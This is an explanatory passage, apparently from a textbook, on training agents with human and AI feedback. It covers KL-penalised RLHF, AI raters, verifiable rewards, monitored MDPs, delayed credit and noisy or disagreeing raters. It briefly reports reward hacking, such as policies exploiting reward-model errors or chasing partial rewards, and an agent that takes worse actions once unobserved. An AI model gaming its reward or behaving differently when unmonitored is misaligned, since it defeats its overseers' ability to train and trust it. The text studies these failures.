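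The best compromise between reward and penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the starting model towards high-reward answers. Suppose the starting model gives a helpful answer with probability 0.1 and an unhelpful one with probability 0.9, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The probability of the helpful answer rises to 0.23 at β = 1, 0.45 at β = 0.5 and more than 0.999 at β = 0.1. An answer that the starting model would never give keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

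The penalty exists because the reward model has only learned from answers that resemble the starting model's. Its scores may be wrong for very different answers, and further training would then exploit the mistakes. A more accurate reward model should therefore allow a weaker penalty. Experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) fit this expectation. Runs with 70-billion-parameter reward models did better when the researchers lowered β from 0.05 to 0.0325, but runs with smaller reward models did not.

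Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. However, the reinforcement learning stage made the model worse at some standard language tests. The company recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary next-word prediction into that stage, so even a pre-trained model needed a training signal besides the reward to keep what it had already learned.

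A reward model replaces nearly all human judgements of individual answers, but people still have to supply the comparisons it learns from. The contractors had to understand each request well enough to rank the answers, which is the expensive part when the work is difficult.

### AI raters with written criteria

A language model that can follow instructions can compare answers in place of a human rater. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the large-scale use of this method to Anthropic's Constitutional AI. People write a list of principles, such as that an answer should be truthful and should not encourage violence. A language model first criticises and revises its own answers against these principles, and developers fine-tune it on the revised versions. Then a model reads two answers together with a principle and picks the better one. Developers train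 a reward model on these choices, and the rest of the process is the same as in RLHF.

AI raters are much cheaper than human ones. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference judgement costs $1 or more, sometimes over $10, and an AI judgement costs less than a cent. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost at least $100,000 with human raters and less than $1,000 with AI raters. AI raters are also available at any time, which removes the waiting that makes live training so tedious.

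People still choose the principles, and someone has to check whether the AI rater applies them as intended. The rater also relies on a great deal that the principles leave out. A principle such as "choose the more helpful answer" is useful only because the rater learned from human text what people tend to find helpful. An agent trained with such a rater therefore learns from human writing as well as from the people who wrote the principles.

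Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but low in bias, while AI judgements are consistent but biased. The difference matters because averaging reduces noise but not bias. If each of several people independently picks the better answer 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, and a majority of a hundred or so is almost always right. But an AI rater that favours its own style will make the same mistake about a pair of answers however often the developers ask it. Researchers have found that language models tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models. Human errors aren't always independent, so the rule is only approximate.

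According to Lambert, some early studies found that AI feedback could completely replace human feedback, especially when the researchers tested only conversation. Later studies with broader tests, including reasoning, got the best results by sending the difficult cases to people and the rest to an AI. He knows of no study that has settled the right balance across many kinds of task, and he expects that human data will never disappear entirely. Companies seem to agree, since they still treat their human data as a major competitive advantage. Public comparisons may also overstate how well AI raters work, because developers now use AI for most evaluation too, and an AI judge may share the biases of the AI whose ratings trained the model.

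### Automatic checks

For some tasks, a program can check the result without imitating anyone's judgement. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, run software on test cases, or verify that each step of a formal proof follows from the previous ones. Using these checks as the reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained this way, so people didn't have to judge its millions of episodes.

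With an automatic check, the human work comes at the beginning. Someone has to choose the problems and supply the solutions or tests. With a formal proof, someone has to make sure that the statement the program checks is the one people care about. If an engineer spends an hour writing tests for one programming problem and the agent attempts it 1,000 times, that is 3.6 seconds of human time per attempt, about as long as the contractors needed to compare two clips of a video game. But a contractor could not have judged a program that quickly, and a million attempts would take no more of the engineer's time than 1,000.

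Lambert describes automatic checks as an addition to human preferences. In his account, preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure, while verifiable rewards improve performance on tasks whose answers can be checked. Developers thus use the two mainly for different parts of a model's behaviour, so comparing their results on the same task would often make little sense.

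Abramson and colleagues wrote programs that detected whether the agent in their simulated house had completed six kinds of simple task, such as lifting an object or naming its colour. They trained some agents on these checks instead of the learned reward model. These agents did well on the six tasks but poorly when people judged them on 162 situations taken from real interactions, where the agents trained on human judgements did well. The researchers suspect that the checks covered too little of what people ask for. More checks might have closed the gap, but the researchers report that even these six took considerable effort to write and broke easily.

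Rubrics are an attempt to extend automatic checks to tasks like these. A rubric is a list of criteria for one request, and an AI rater decides which of them the answer meets. In one of Lambert's examples, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The strict criteria include listing exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period. The softer ones include using clear and engaging language. A program could count the artefacts, but an AI rater has to decide whether the language is engaging.

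Rubrics can also have weights. In a prompt for science questions, essential points count up to 5 and common mistakes count −1 or −2. An answer with one essential point worth 5, one optional point worth 1 and a mistake worth −2 gets 4 by a simple sum. Such a score gives the agent more information than a yes or no, and Lambert reports meaningful improvements in scientific reasoning and factual accuracy from training on such scores. A language model usually writes the rubric too, in this case from a reference answer. An expert may then only need to write or approve the reference answer, but if she leaves out something important, it will probably be missing from the rubric too, and no attempt at the question will be graded on it.

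## Rare, missing and late rewards

A household robot can go a whole day without a green press for different reasons. It may never have got a cup into the sink, so its owner had nothing to reward. It may have cleared the table while she was at work. Or it may have repotted a plant, and she won't know for a month whether the plant will survive. These problems need different remedies, although people often call them all "sparse reward". An owner who watches all day will still find nothing to reward if the robot never succeeds, and even a perfect robot gets no feedback when nobody is home.

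### When success is rare

Suppose a task takes ten correct choices in a row and the robot has four options each time. If it picks at random, it gets all ten right about once in a million (4¹⁰) attempts. In general, a task with k choices among b options takes about bᵏ attempts. At ten seconds per judgement, the owner should expect to spend about 2,900 hours before seeing one success. An eleventh choice would raise this to more than 11,600 hours.

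Prior knowledge makes success much more likely. A robot that already makes each choice correctly half the time succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, while one that is right 90% of the time succeeds about once in three. Karpathy's web-browsing agent had no such knowledge and never started learning.

The usual remedy for a beginner is to reward partial progress. If the owner also presses green when the first five choices are right, the robot needs about 1,000 attempts to find the first half. Once it can repeat that half reliably, it needs about 1,000 more to find the second. Judging all these attempts takes less than six hours. If she rewards every correct choice, the robot needs about 40 attempts, which take her seven minutes to judge.

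However, she has to know which choices are correct, and the robot may pursue the partial rewards for their own sake, as the agents in Montezuma's Revenge did. Progress can also be hard to recognise. If the only way to the kitchen leads around a sofa, rewarding every step closer to the sink will teach the robot to push against the sofa.

Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, point out that a reward normally has two functions. It determines which outcome is best, and it guides the agent's exploration on the way there. They use human judgements only for exploration, in a method called Human Guided Exploration, or HuGE. The robot has a goal, such as a particular arrangement of blocks, and repeats the following steps:

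1. It keeps a record of the situations it has reached so far.
2. People look at two of these situations and choose the one that is closer to the goal. A neural network learns from their choices to estimate the distance to the goal, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as a reward model.
3. The robot picks a recorded situation, usually one with a short estimated distance, and returns to it.
4. From there it tries random actions, which may lead to new situations.
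5. It learns from everything it did, whether or not it got closer to the goal.

The last step works without any reward. If the robot meant to put a cup in the sink but put it on the table, its movements are still an example of how to put a cup on the table. The robot trains on many such examples, each labelled with the situation it actually reached, and learns to reach any situation in its record. Researchers call this hindsight relabelling.

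Mistaken comparisons therefore slow the robot down, but they don't teach it a wrong goal. They don't block the right path either, because the choice in the third step is partly random. The probability of picking a situation with estimated distance d is proportional to exp(−αd), where α sets how strongly the estimates affect the choice. If two situations have estimated distances of 1 and 3, at α = 1 the robot starts from the first 88% of the time and from the second 12%. Even if people have ranked the two backwards, the robot still explores from the better one about once in eight attempts.

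Torne and colleagues first tested HuGE on six simulated tasks, including stacking blocks and operating a kitchen, with a program supplying the comparisons. A standard learner rewarded only at the goal got too few rewards to learn any purposeful behaviour. HuGE eventually did as well as a version that always explored from the best available starting point. It also did better than a method that turned the comparisons into a reward for the robot to maximise.

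For the kitchen task, 109 people in 13 countries then made 2,678 comparisons through a website, whenever it suited them. Thirty comparisons took less than two minutes on average, so together they spent about three hours. The robot learned better from these people than from the program, perhaps because the program's measure of distance was too simple.

Torne and colleagues also trained a physical robot. It learned to pick up and place objects with about 130 comparisons during 20 hours of practice, and to draw with 150 comparisons during 6 hours. At the crowd's pace, that is ten minutes or less of human time per task, far less than most of the methods described so far require. But the robot also started with five demonstrations, because learning from scratch on real hardware can be too slow to be practical. In simulation, asking for comparisons more often shortened practice but increased the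 total number of comparisons, so the best rate depends on whether robot time or human time is scarcer.

HuGE needs someone to give the robot its goal, so it does not train with human reward alone. The goal must also be a situation the robot can reach and recognise. That suits a job like putting cups in a sink, but not one like keeping a toddler away from the stove, which has no final situation to reach.

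### What silence means

Even an owner who is at home will not respond to everything the robot does. The simplest rule is to count her silence as a reward of zero. Suppose two green presses have raised the robot's estimate for closing its gripper on a cup to 0.75, and the owner then leaves the room. If each silence moves the estimate halfway to zero, it falls to 0.38 after one more cup and 0.19 after a second, so the robot gradually unlearns a skill that nobody has criticised. Likewise, an estimate of −0.5 for splashing water on the floor rises to −0.25 and then to −0.13, so bad habits can return while she is away.

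TAMER instead skips its correction when the trainer is silent. This protects what the agent has learned, but it also discards any information in the silence.

A third approach is to infer the meaning of silence from the trainer's habits. Suppose an owner presses green after 80% of correct actions, presses red after only 30% of mistakes, and otherwise does nothing. The robot tries something new that it considers equally likely to be right or wrong, and she stays silent. Silence follows 20% of correct actions and 70% of mistakes, so the probability that the action was correct is now

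0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7) = 0.22

If an owner punishes 80% of mistakes but praises only 30% of correct actions, her silence raises the probability that the action was correct to 0.78. If she responds to mistakes and correct actions equally often, silence carries no information about the action, so TAMER's rule loses none.

The robot has to learn her habits and the task at the same time, which is difficult. It could compare many combinations of habits and tasks to find the one that best explains all her presses and silences, but this gets harder as the task grows. Habits also change. As MacGlashan and colleagues noted, trainers give less feedback as learning goes on, so an owner's silence might mean disapproval on the first day and contentment by the tenth.

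The robot also has to consider whether the owner was watching. If the generous owner in the first example is out half the time, silence follows 60% of correct actions and 85% of mistakes, so the probability that an action followed by silence was correct is 0.41. If the robot can tell that the house is empty, the probability stays at 0.5, because nobody was there to give a reward.

### Rewards that exist but stay hidden

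Reinforcement learning usually describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) extends this description to cases where the agent cannot always see its reward. The paper's example is also a household robot, which gets feedback from its owner and from sensors around the home, but the owner goes out and the sensors don't cover every room.

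A monitored Markov decision process, or Mon-MDP, has two parts. The environment has states, actions and rewards as usual, and every action produces a reward whether or not anyone sees it. The monitor determines what the agent gets to see. It has its own state, such as whether the owner is at home, and the agent may be able to influence it, for example by calling her or by moving into a room with a sensor. At each step, the monitor shows the agent either a number or a symbol, ⊥, which means that no reward is visible. Monitoring can also have a reward of its own, usually a penalty for the trouble it causes. The agent's goal is to maximise

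(r₁ + m₁) + γ(r₂ + m₂) + γ²(r₃ + m₃) + …

where r is the environment's reward and m is the monitor's reward. The hidden rewards count in full. If the robot spills water while its owner is out, that is as bad as if she had been watching. Active reinforcement learning, where the agent can see any reward by paying a fixed amount, is a simpler case.

For example, suppose the robot has to carry a full glass of water to the bedroom every day. If it goes over the carpet, it spills some, which is worth −1. The route over the tiles is slow and gets in people's way, which is worth −0.2. The robot can make the trip before or after its owner leaves for work.

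A learner that counts ⊥ as zero values both routes at 0 once she has left, so it waits until she is gone and then picks a route at random, for a true average reward of −0.6. A learner that ignores ⊥ does no better if it keeps separate estimates for the empty house, because those estimates stay at their starting value of 0. The solution is to estimate each route's reward regardless of who is at home. The robot then learns from a few monitored trips that the carpet is worth −1 and the tiles −0.2, and it takes the tiles whether or not she is there.

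Parisi and colleagues found the same kinds of failure in a grid of nine squares, where the agent could ask for monitoring at a small penalty. When they counted ⊥ as zero, the agent walked across squares worth −10 and didn't ask for monitoring there. When the agent ignored ⊥, it kept asking for monitoring long after it had learned the way. An agent that estimates the hidden rewards can provably learn the best policy, but only if there is a finite number of situations that it can keep revisiting, the monitor never shows a false reward, and every reward is visible at least some of the time.

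Hidden rewards also complicate exploration. Many algorithms explore optimistically, assuming that an unfamiliar action is very good until experience shows otherwise. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a grid with a small coin nearby and a large coin further away, where the agent can see a coin's value only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are equally valuable and takes the nearer one. It never sees that coin's value, so it never revises that assumption. To find out that the large coin is better, it would have to press the button and take a known penalty.

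### When some rewards are never visible

The owner might never be at home in the evening, so the robot would never get feedback on its evening chores. No amount of experience could then prove which policy is best. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) give the agent the goal of doing as well as possible in the worst case. They illustrate this with a choice between three directions. One leads to a snake, another to gold bars, and the third to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent can never see where the third direction leads, so it takes the gold to avoid the risk of a snake.

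Their algorithm builds on an optimistic one, which adds a bonus of β/√N to the estimated reward of an action whose reward the agent has seen N times. With β = 1, the bonus is 0.5 after 4 observations and 0.1 after 100. If the reward is never visible, the bonus never shrinks and the agent keeps trying the action forever. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore assume the lowest possible reward for any action whose reward the agent has not yet seen. But this would also discourage the agent from trying actions whose rewards are visible only occasionally, so the agent sometimes ignores its task and explores just to see new rewards.

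The agent learned faster than with an earlier method in about four dozen test problems. The paper also gives the first proven limit on how much experience an agent needs in a Mon-MDP. In an ordinary home, however, this policy could make a robot very cautious. If the robot treats every situation separately, it won't clear the table in the evening because nobody has ever rewarded it for doing so then.

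A neural network can avoid this by applying what it learned under supervision to similar unsupervised situations. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) tested this with a simulated robot that waters plants in a room of 100 squares. The robot earned +1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for overwatering and −0.2 for pouring water on the floor. The room has more than 10²¹ possible states, far too many for a table.

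In one experiment, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room. It learned to water the plants about equally well in both halves, and its reward predictions were as accurate on the right as on the left. Under the strict theory, this problem is unsolvable because the robot saw nothing to rule out the possibility that plants on the right should stay dry. The robot succeeded because the plants in both halves were in fact alike.

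Mohammedalamen and Bowling then placed cacti only in the unmonitored half, where watering one carried a penalty of 1. The cacti looked different from the other plants, but the robot watered them about as often because it never saw the penalty.

As a remedy, they trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models made similar predictions for familiar plants, because they were all trained on the same rewards, but their predictions could differ for unfamiliar ones. At each stage of training, the program drew ten models at random and adjusted the policy to score well on whichever predicted the least reward. In this experiment the robot had already learned about cacti in the monitored half, and the unmonitored half contained several new kinds of plant. The original robot watered one of the new kinds about four times per episode, while the cautious robot watered it about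 0.8 times and watered ordinary plants more often.

This kind of caution helps only if the models disagree. If all 500 have learned that anything green needs water, even the most pessimistic one will recommend watering the cactus. An owner who can watch only a small fraction of what a general-purpose robot does therefore depends heavily on how it generalises, so she should probably use her time to show it varied situations rather than similar ones.

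The Mon-MDP framework also assumes that every unobserved action has a definite reward. This seems reasonable for spilled water, because the owner would have pressed red if she had been there. The assumption is less clearly reasonable for a task that no one has ever thought about.

### Reaction time

A reward can also be late because the trainer needs a moment to react, a rater has to review finished work, or the outcome isn't known yet. The trainer's reaction delay is short, but in a fast task the agent may have done several other things by the time the reward arrives.

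Knox and Stone divide the credit for a reward among a TAMER agent's recent actions. They assume that the trainer is responding to a single action and that her reaction time follows a known probability distribution, with zero probability below 0.2 seconds. Each action's share of the credit is the probability that she was responding to it.

In Mountain Car, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that reaction times were spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If the trainer presses a button just as an action ends, the shares are as follows:

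| Time before the press | Part within 0.2–0.6 seconds | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.15 seconds | none | 0 |
| 0.15–0.30 seconds | 0.10 seconds | 0.25 |
| 0.30–0.45 seconds | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |
| 0.45–0.60 seconds | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |

The agent combines its predictions for these actions, weighted by their shares, and compares the result with the actual reward. It then corrects each prediction in proportion to its share. If every prediction is 0, the reward is 1 and the step size is 0.1, an agent that keeps a separate estimate for each action raises the estimates by 0, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.0375. Some credit always goes to the wrong actions, but Knox and Stone expect little harm because those actions are at least recent. In Tetris, where each action took more than a second, TAMER did not need to divide the credit.

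Even short delays can make a trainer's feedback useless if the algorithm ignores them. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) trained agents in a maze of 64 squares. The agents received a programmed reward for reaching the goal, and a program standing in for a human trainer gave +1 for steps towards the goal and −1 for other steps. In some runs, 30% of this feedback came immediately, 60% one step late and 10% two steps late.

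Adding the feedback to the programmed reward clearly helped a standard learner when there was no delay, but with the delay, the learner did about as well as one that got no feedback. The delay averaged only 0.8 steps, but 70% of the signals arrived after the agent had taken another action, so a wrong turn could get the praise meant for the right turn before it.

The researchers' own algorithm, DQN-TAMER, learns to predict the future programmed reward and the trainer's feedback separately, spreading each feedback signal over the last three steps. The agent picks the action with the highest weighted sum of the two predictions. The weight on the trainer's feedback shrinks by 0.01% at every step, so it halves after about 6,900 steps. The algorithm worked well with delayed feedback even though it assumed that all three delays were equally common, so a rough model of the trainer's reaction time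 seems to be enough.

Arakawa and colleagues also tested what happens when the trainer leaves after 30 episodes. An agent that learned only from the trainer's feedback stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER continued to learn from the programmed reward. An agent trained with human reward alone has no such backup, unless it has a reward model that can replace the trainer.

With DQN-TAMER, a small robot car learned to find its way through a physical maze from a person's facial expressions, which were read by a camera. A happy expression counted as +1, and expressions such as anger or disgust counted as −1. The car learned even though the camera system misread about 15% of expressions. This is encouraging for training robots without a remote, but the demonstration had no comparison group, and a person can look angry for reasons unrelated to the robot.

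### Verdicts after the work is done

When a rater reviews a recording, it is clear which behaviour the reward refers to, but the agent may have changed since the recording was made. Suppose that on Monday the household robot tries a detour that is better than its usual route. Its owner watches the recording on Friday and praises the detour, but by then the robot has learned the shortest route. An algorithm like COACH, which treats feedback as a comparison with the agent's current behaviour, would push the robot back towards the detour. A reward model trained on comparisons between recorded clips is less affected, because the agent's later learning doesn't change which clip is better.

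The longest delays occur when the result itself takes time, as with the repotted plant. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 that comes 1,000 steps after an action is worth only about 0.00004 at the time of the action. A designer can prevent this shrinkage by setting the discount factor to 1, as is common for language models, but the agent still has to work out which of the 1,000 steps deserve credit.

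Suppose one early choice in a month-long project raises the chance of success from 45% to 55%. To distinguish this effect from luck with reasonable confidence, the agent needs to see the results of about 200 projects with each option. At one verdict a month, that would take about 33 years. Many copies of the agent could work in parallel, but people would still have to judge about 400 projects to settle one choice. The agent also learns about its other choices from the same verdicts, but each of those choices adds random variation that makes the effects of the others harder to detect.

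Language models have a milder version of this problem, since an answer of hundreds or thousands of tokens gets only one score from the reward model. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides this score among the tokens. Reward models usually use attention, a mechanism that gives each token a weight, which sets how much the token influences the next stage of the calculation. Chan and colleagues take these weights from the reward model's last layer, scale them to add up to 1, and use them as the tokens' shares of the score.

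Suppose a model answers a question about Australia with "The capital is Sydney" and the reward model gives the answer −2. If 70% of the reward model's attention is on "Sydney", that word gets −1.4 and the other words share −0.6. Training then mostly discourages the wrong city and barely affects the harmless words before it. Splitting the reward this way needs almost no extra computing, because the reward model already calculates the attention weights.

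Extra rewards along the way can change which behaviour is best, as the robot that shuttled back and forth in front of its trainer showed. Chan and colleagues rely on a known condition under which this can't happen. The designer gives every situation s a score Φ(s), and for a move from s to s′ the agent receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 1, the hallway has a score of 0.4 and the spot next to the sink has a score of 0.9. The robot gains 0.5 when it moves from the hallway to the sink and loses 0.5 when it moves back, so it gains nothing overall by going in circles. A person with two buttons would find this hard to imitate, because she would have to punish every step back exactly as much as she had rewarded the step forward.

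For language models, if the shares replace the final score and later tokens are not discounted, every complete answer earns the same total as before, so the best answers are still the best. That would be true of any division, including one that penalizes the wrong words, and a word can attract a lot of attention without being the reason for a low score. Chan and colleagues report faster and more stable training in three settings, including dialogue, which suggests that the weights are at least somewhat informative. But the rater has still only compared whole answers, and the word-level detail comes from the reward model's estimate of what mattered to her.

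People could instead judge each step of the work, but this takes far more of their time and requires them to recognise a good step before they know how it will turn out. The owner of the repotted plant could reward the robot immediately for using enough soil and leaving the roots intact. The robot would get its feedback a month earlier, but it would learn to follow her beliefs about repotting, even if plants repotted that way tend to die.

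## Raters who are inconsistent or disagree

An owner with mistaken beliefs about repotting may still apply them consistently, but many raters contradict themselves. An agent that serves several people also has to deal with raters who contradict each other. Both problems arose in an experiment in an online chat room in 2000.

### A chat agent with 254 trainers

LambdaMOO is a text-only virtual world where users move between rooms, talk, and type commands such as "hug". In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe a software agent they placed in its Living Room, a public room that usually held between five and twenty people. Cobot already answered questions about who talked to whom. From 10 May to 10 October 2000, it also acted unprompted every few minutes, choosing among nine actions. It could stay silent, introduce two users to each other, comment on the mood in the room, bring up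 a topic in one of four ways, or start one of two kinds of "roll call". A roll call was a local game in which someone announced a sentiment, such as being tired of Monica Lewinsky, and everyone who shared it joined in.

Any user could type a command to reward or punish the agent. Hugging or spanking it, which users already did for fun, counted as a weaker reward or punishment. The agent attributed all this feedback to its latest unprompted action, but some users were responding to its answers to their questions.

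In five months Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions, and users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, about one in twenty. The feedback came from 254 people. Of these, 218 responded 20 times or fewer, and 15 responded 50 times or more. The most active, whom the researchers call User M, responded to 594 actions.

Average reward normally rises when reinforcement learning works, but Cobot's fell even though the agent had learned what its keenest trainers wanted. User M liked roll calls, and Cobot's learned policy for this user chose them with a probability of 0.99, compared with 0.22 for an agent that picks at random. User S preferred comments on the mood in the room, and the probability of these rose from 0.11 to 0.38. Cobot's choice of actions shifted towards either user's taste when that user entered the room, and became more even again when they left.

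Isbell and colleagues give two reasons why the reward fell. The first is that people's tastes drift. LambdaMOO users valued novelty, so a feature that amused them at first could later annoy them. The second is that satisfied users stop responding. Users M and S both gave less feedback as the experiment went on, although Cobot was by then doing what they liked.

The logs support the second reason better than the first. Total feedback, rewards and punishments together, fell along with the average reward. Users who had turned against the agent would probably have punished it more. But bored users may also fall silent, and the researchers concede that drift was hard to measure. The study also had no comparison group, and its five months of conversation can't be repeated. Still, a designer who looked only at the average reward would have concluded that the training had failed.

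### Four sources of conflicting feedback

Conflicting rewards can have at least four causes, and they need different remedies.

A random error is a mistake the rater would probably not repeat. For example, the owner of the household robot might press red when she means to press green, or misread what the robot is doing.

Drift is a lasting change in one person. In March the owner likes the robot to vacuum in the evening, and by June the noise bothers her. (Her feedback can also change because the robot has improved, as it did with the virtual dogs, or because the robot has influenced what she wants.)

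Lasting disagreement occurs when people consistently want different things. For example, the owner wants the mugs on the shelf, her husband wants them in the cupboard, and neither would change their answer next year.

Systematic bias is an error that pushes many judgements in the same direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of raters who prefer a fluent wrong answer, and recommends checking facts or hiring experts. It also recommends periodic audits and calibration tasks to test whether a rater's standard has drifted.

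Repeating questions can separate most of these causes. If the owner contradicts herself within the hour, the likely cause is random error. If she contradicts herself more often after three months, the increase is probably drift, and if her husband contradicts her more often than she contradicts herself, the two of them disagree. None of these tests reveals a bias that everyone shares. Someone has to check for that by comparing the judgements with an outcome, such as whether the repotted plant survived.

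Some apparent errors also disappear when the agent knows more about the situation. One of Cobot's trainers, User O, seemed to especially dislike roll calls after several in a row. User O's feedback would have looked erratic to an agent that didn't track recent roll calls.

Making a robot less sensitive to mistaken rewards also makes it slower to adapt when its owner changes her mind. A robot that moves its estimate halfway towards each new reward adapts quickly, but the sign of the estimate always matches the latest press. If the owner presses the wrong button 40% of the time, the robot is wrong about 40% of the time, however long she has trained it. If it moves only a tenth of the way, its estimate reflects roughly the last 19 presses, and it is wrong about a fifth of the time. But after she changes her mind, it can take seven correct presses to reverse a firm estimate, and more if some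 of them are mistakes.

### What random error costs

Angluin and Laird introduced a simple model of random error, in which chance corrupts each label independently of the others. Suppose a fraction ε of yes/no labels is wrong. If a yes counts as +1 and a no as −1, the average label for a good action is (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε, instead of 1. At ε = 0.25 the average is only 0.5, so the signal is half as strong. The random variation in an average of n labels shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the agent needs four times as many labels to make up for this. In general, the number of labels it needs grows in proportion to

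1 / (1 − 2ε)²

Wrong labels multiply the number of labels needed by about 1.6 if 10% are wrong, 4 at 25%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. At 50% the labels contain no information, so no number of them is enough. If a task would take 1,000 one-minute judgements from a perfect rater, or about 17 hours, a rater who is wrong 40% of the time would need more than 400 hours.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a similar result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Under the paper's assumptions, the trained model falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), where d is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of comparisons and ε is the probability that a comparison's label is flipped. To keep this limit the same as ε rises, n has to grow in proportion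 to 1/(1 − 2ε)².

They also correct the training for the errors. If 25% of the labels are wrong, their method gives each comparison a weight of 1.5 as labelled and −0.5 with the label reversed. The true preference then gets an average weight of 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 1, and the false one gets 0.25 × 1.5 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0, so the errors cancel out on average. In tests with artificially reversed labels, ordinary DPO did much worse when many labels were wrong, and the corrected version got worse by less. The correction still requires the extra labels, as well as an estimate of ε, the fraction of labels that are wrong.

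If all disagreement between raters came from independent errors, collecting more labels would overcome it fairly cheaply. Two raters who each err at rate ε agree with probability a = (1 − ε)² + ε², so (1 − 2ε)² = 2a − 1. The 73% agreement between InstructGPT's contractors would then correspond to an error rate of 16%, and training would require about 2.2 times as many labels as with perfect raters.

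### Weighing raters by their reliability

An agent can also take a rater's reliability into account when it decides what to do. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, treat each label as a statement that an action was right or wrong, rather than as an amount of reward. Their algorithm, Advise, needs one number about the rater, C, which is the probability that a label is correct. If Δ is the number of positive labels for an action minus the number of negative ones, then

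P(action is good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

This is Bayes' rule with a prior that the action is equally likely to be good or bad. Only the surplus Δ matters, because a positive and a negative label from the same rater cancel out.

With C = 0.8, one positive label gives a probability of 0.8, a surplus of two gives 0.94 and a surplus of three gives 0.98. With C = 0.55, a surplus of three gives 0.65, and the agent needs a surplus of 14 to reach 0.94. Each label from this less reliable rater adds 0.1 to the surplus on average, so reaching 0.94 takes about 140 labels, compared with three or four from the more reliable rater.

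The agent multiplies these probabilities by those from its own experience. Suppose the robot has to turn left or right, only one direction is correct, and its experience gives left a probability of 0.3. If the labels give left 0.94, the products are 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.28 for left and 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.04 for right. After rescaling, left has a probability of 0.87.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a program as the rater. The agents also received the game's score, so this was not training by human reward alone. With perfect labels after every action, Advise learned much faster than three methods that first convert labels into rewards. When the rater responded half the time and was right 80% of the time, Advise did best in Frogger, but one of the other methods did better in Pac-Man.

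The agent needs a reasonable estimate of C. When the true value was 0.8 and the agent assumed 0.55, the labels barely improved its learning. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially if feedback is rare.

The formula also assumes that each label is independent evidence. If the owner wrongly believes that wooden spoons belong in the dishwasher, she will press green every time the robot puts one there. After five presses, an agent that assumes C = 0.8 calculates a 99.9% probability that she is right.

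Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, extend Advise to several raters of unknown reliability. The agent multiplies the evidence from all of them, so a reliable rater can outweigh a majority. Suppose a rater with C = 0.9 approves of an action and two raters with C = 0.6 disapprove. The approval multiplies the odds that the action is good by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each disapproval divides them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the odds start even, they end at 9/1.5² = 4 to 1 in favour.

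To estimate each rater's reliability, C, the agent alternates between two steps. It uses its current estimates of C to work out which actions are probably good, then updates each rater's C according to how often their labels match those results. In a simulation with eight raters whose reliability ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, all the estimates converged on the true values. A rater who was right only 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time, because the agent learned to reverse the less accurate rater's labels.

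However, these agents also learned from the game's score, which helped to reveal which raters were right. Labels alone may not be enough to tell. If two raters contradict each other about every action, their labels don't show which of them is right. Adding more raters helps only if the designer assumes something about them, for instance that most are right more often than wrong.

The designer also has to assume there is a right answer. If most of the family wants the mugs in the cupboard and the owner wants them on the shelf, the algorithm gives the owner a low C. It then treats her approval of the shelf as evidence against putting the mugs there.

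### How often raters disagree, and why

People who rate language models' answers often disagree. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained experts and members of the public judged the same 209 pairs of answers and could call the two answers equally good. The two groups gave the same verdict 70% of the time, or 77% when the researchers left out ties. They chose opposite answers in only 4.5% of all pairs, so in most disagreements only one group called a tie.

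In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two larger collections. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and they disagreed substantially about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people judged each of about 12,000 pairs, and they disagreed substantially in 24%. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, MultiPref scored 0.27 and HelpSteer2 scored 0.39.

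These percentages don't separate mistakes from real differences in preference. If four raters with identical tastes each pick the wrong answer 16% of the time, at least one will disagree with the others in about half of all pairs. Zhang and colleagues therefore read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. Length played a part in 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one pair, about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer has 356 words and the other has 53. Unclear requests played a part in about a fifth of the disputes. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the disputes in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Other disputes were about layout, literary taste, or whether the model should have refused the request.

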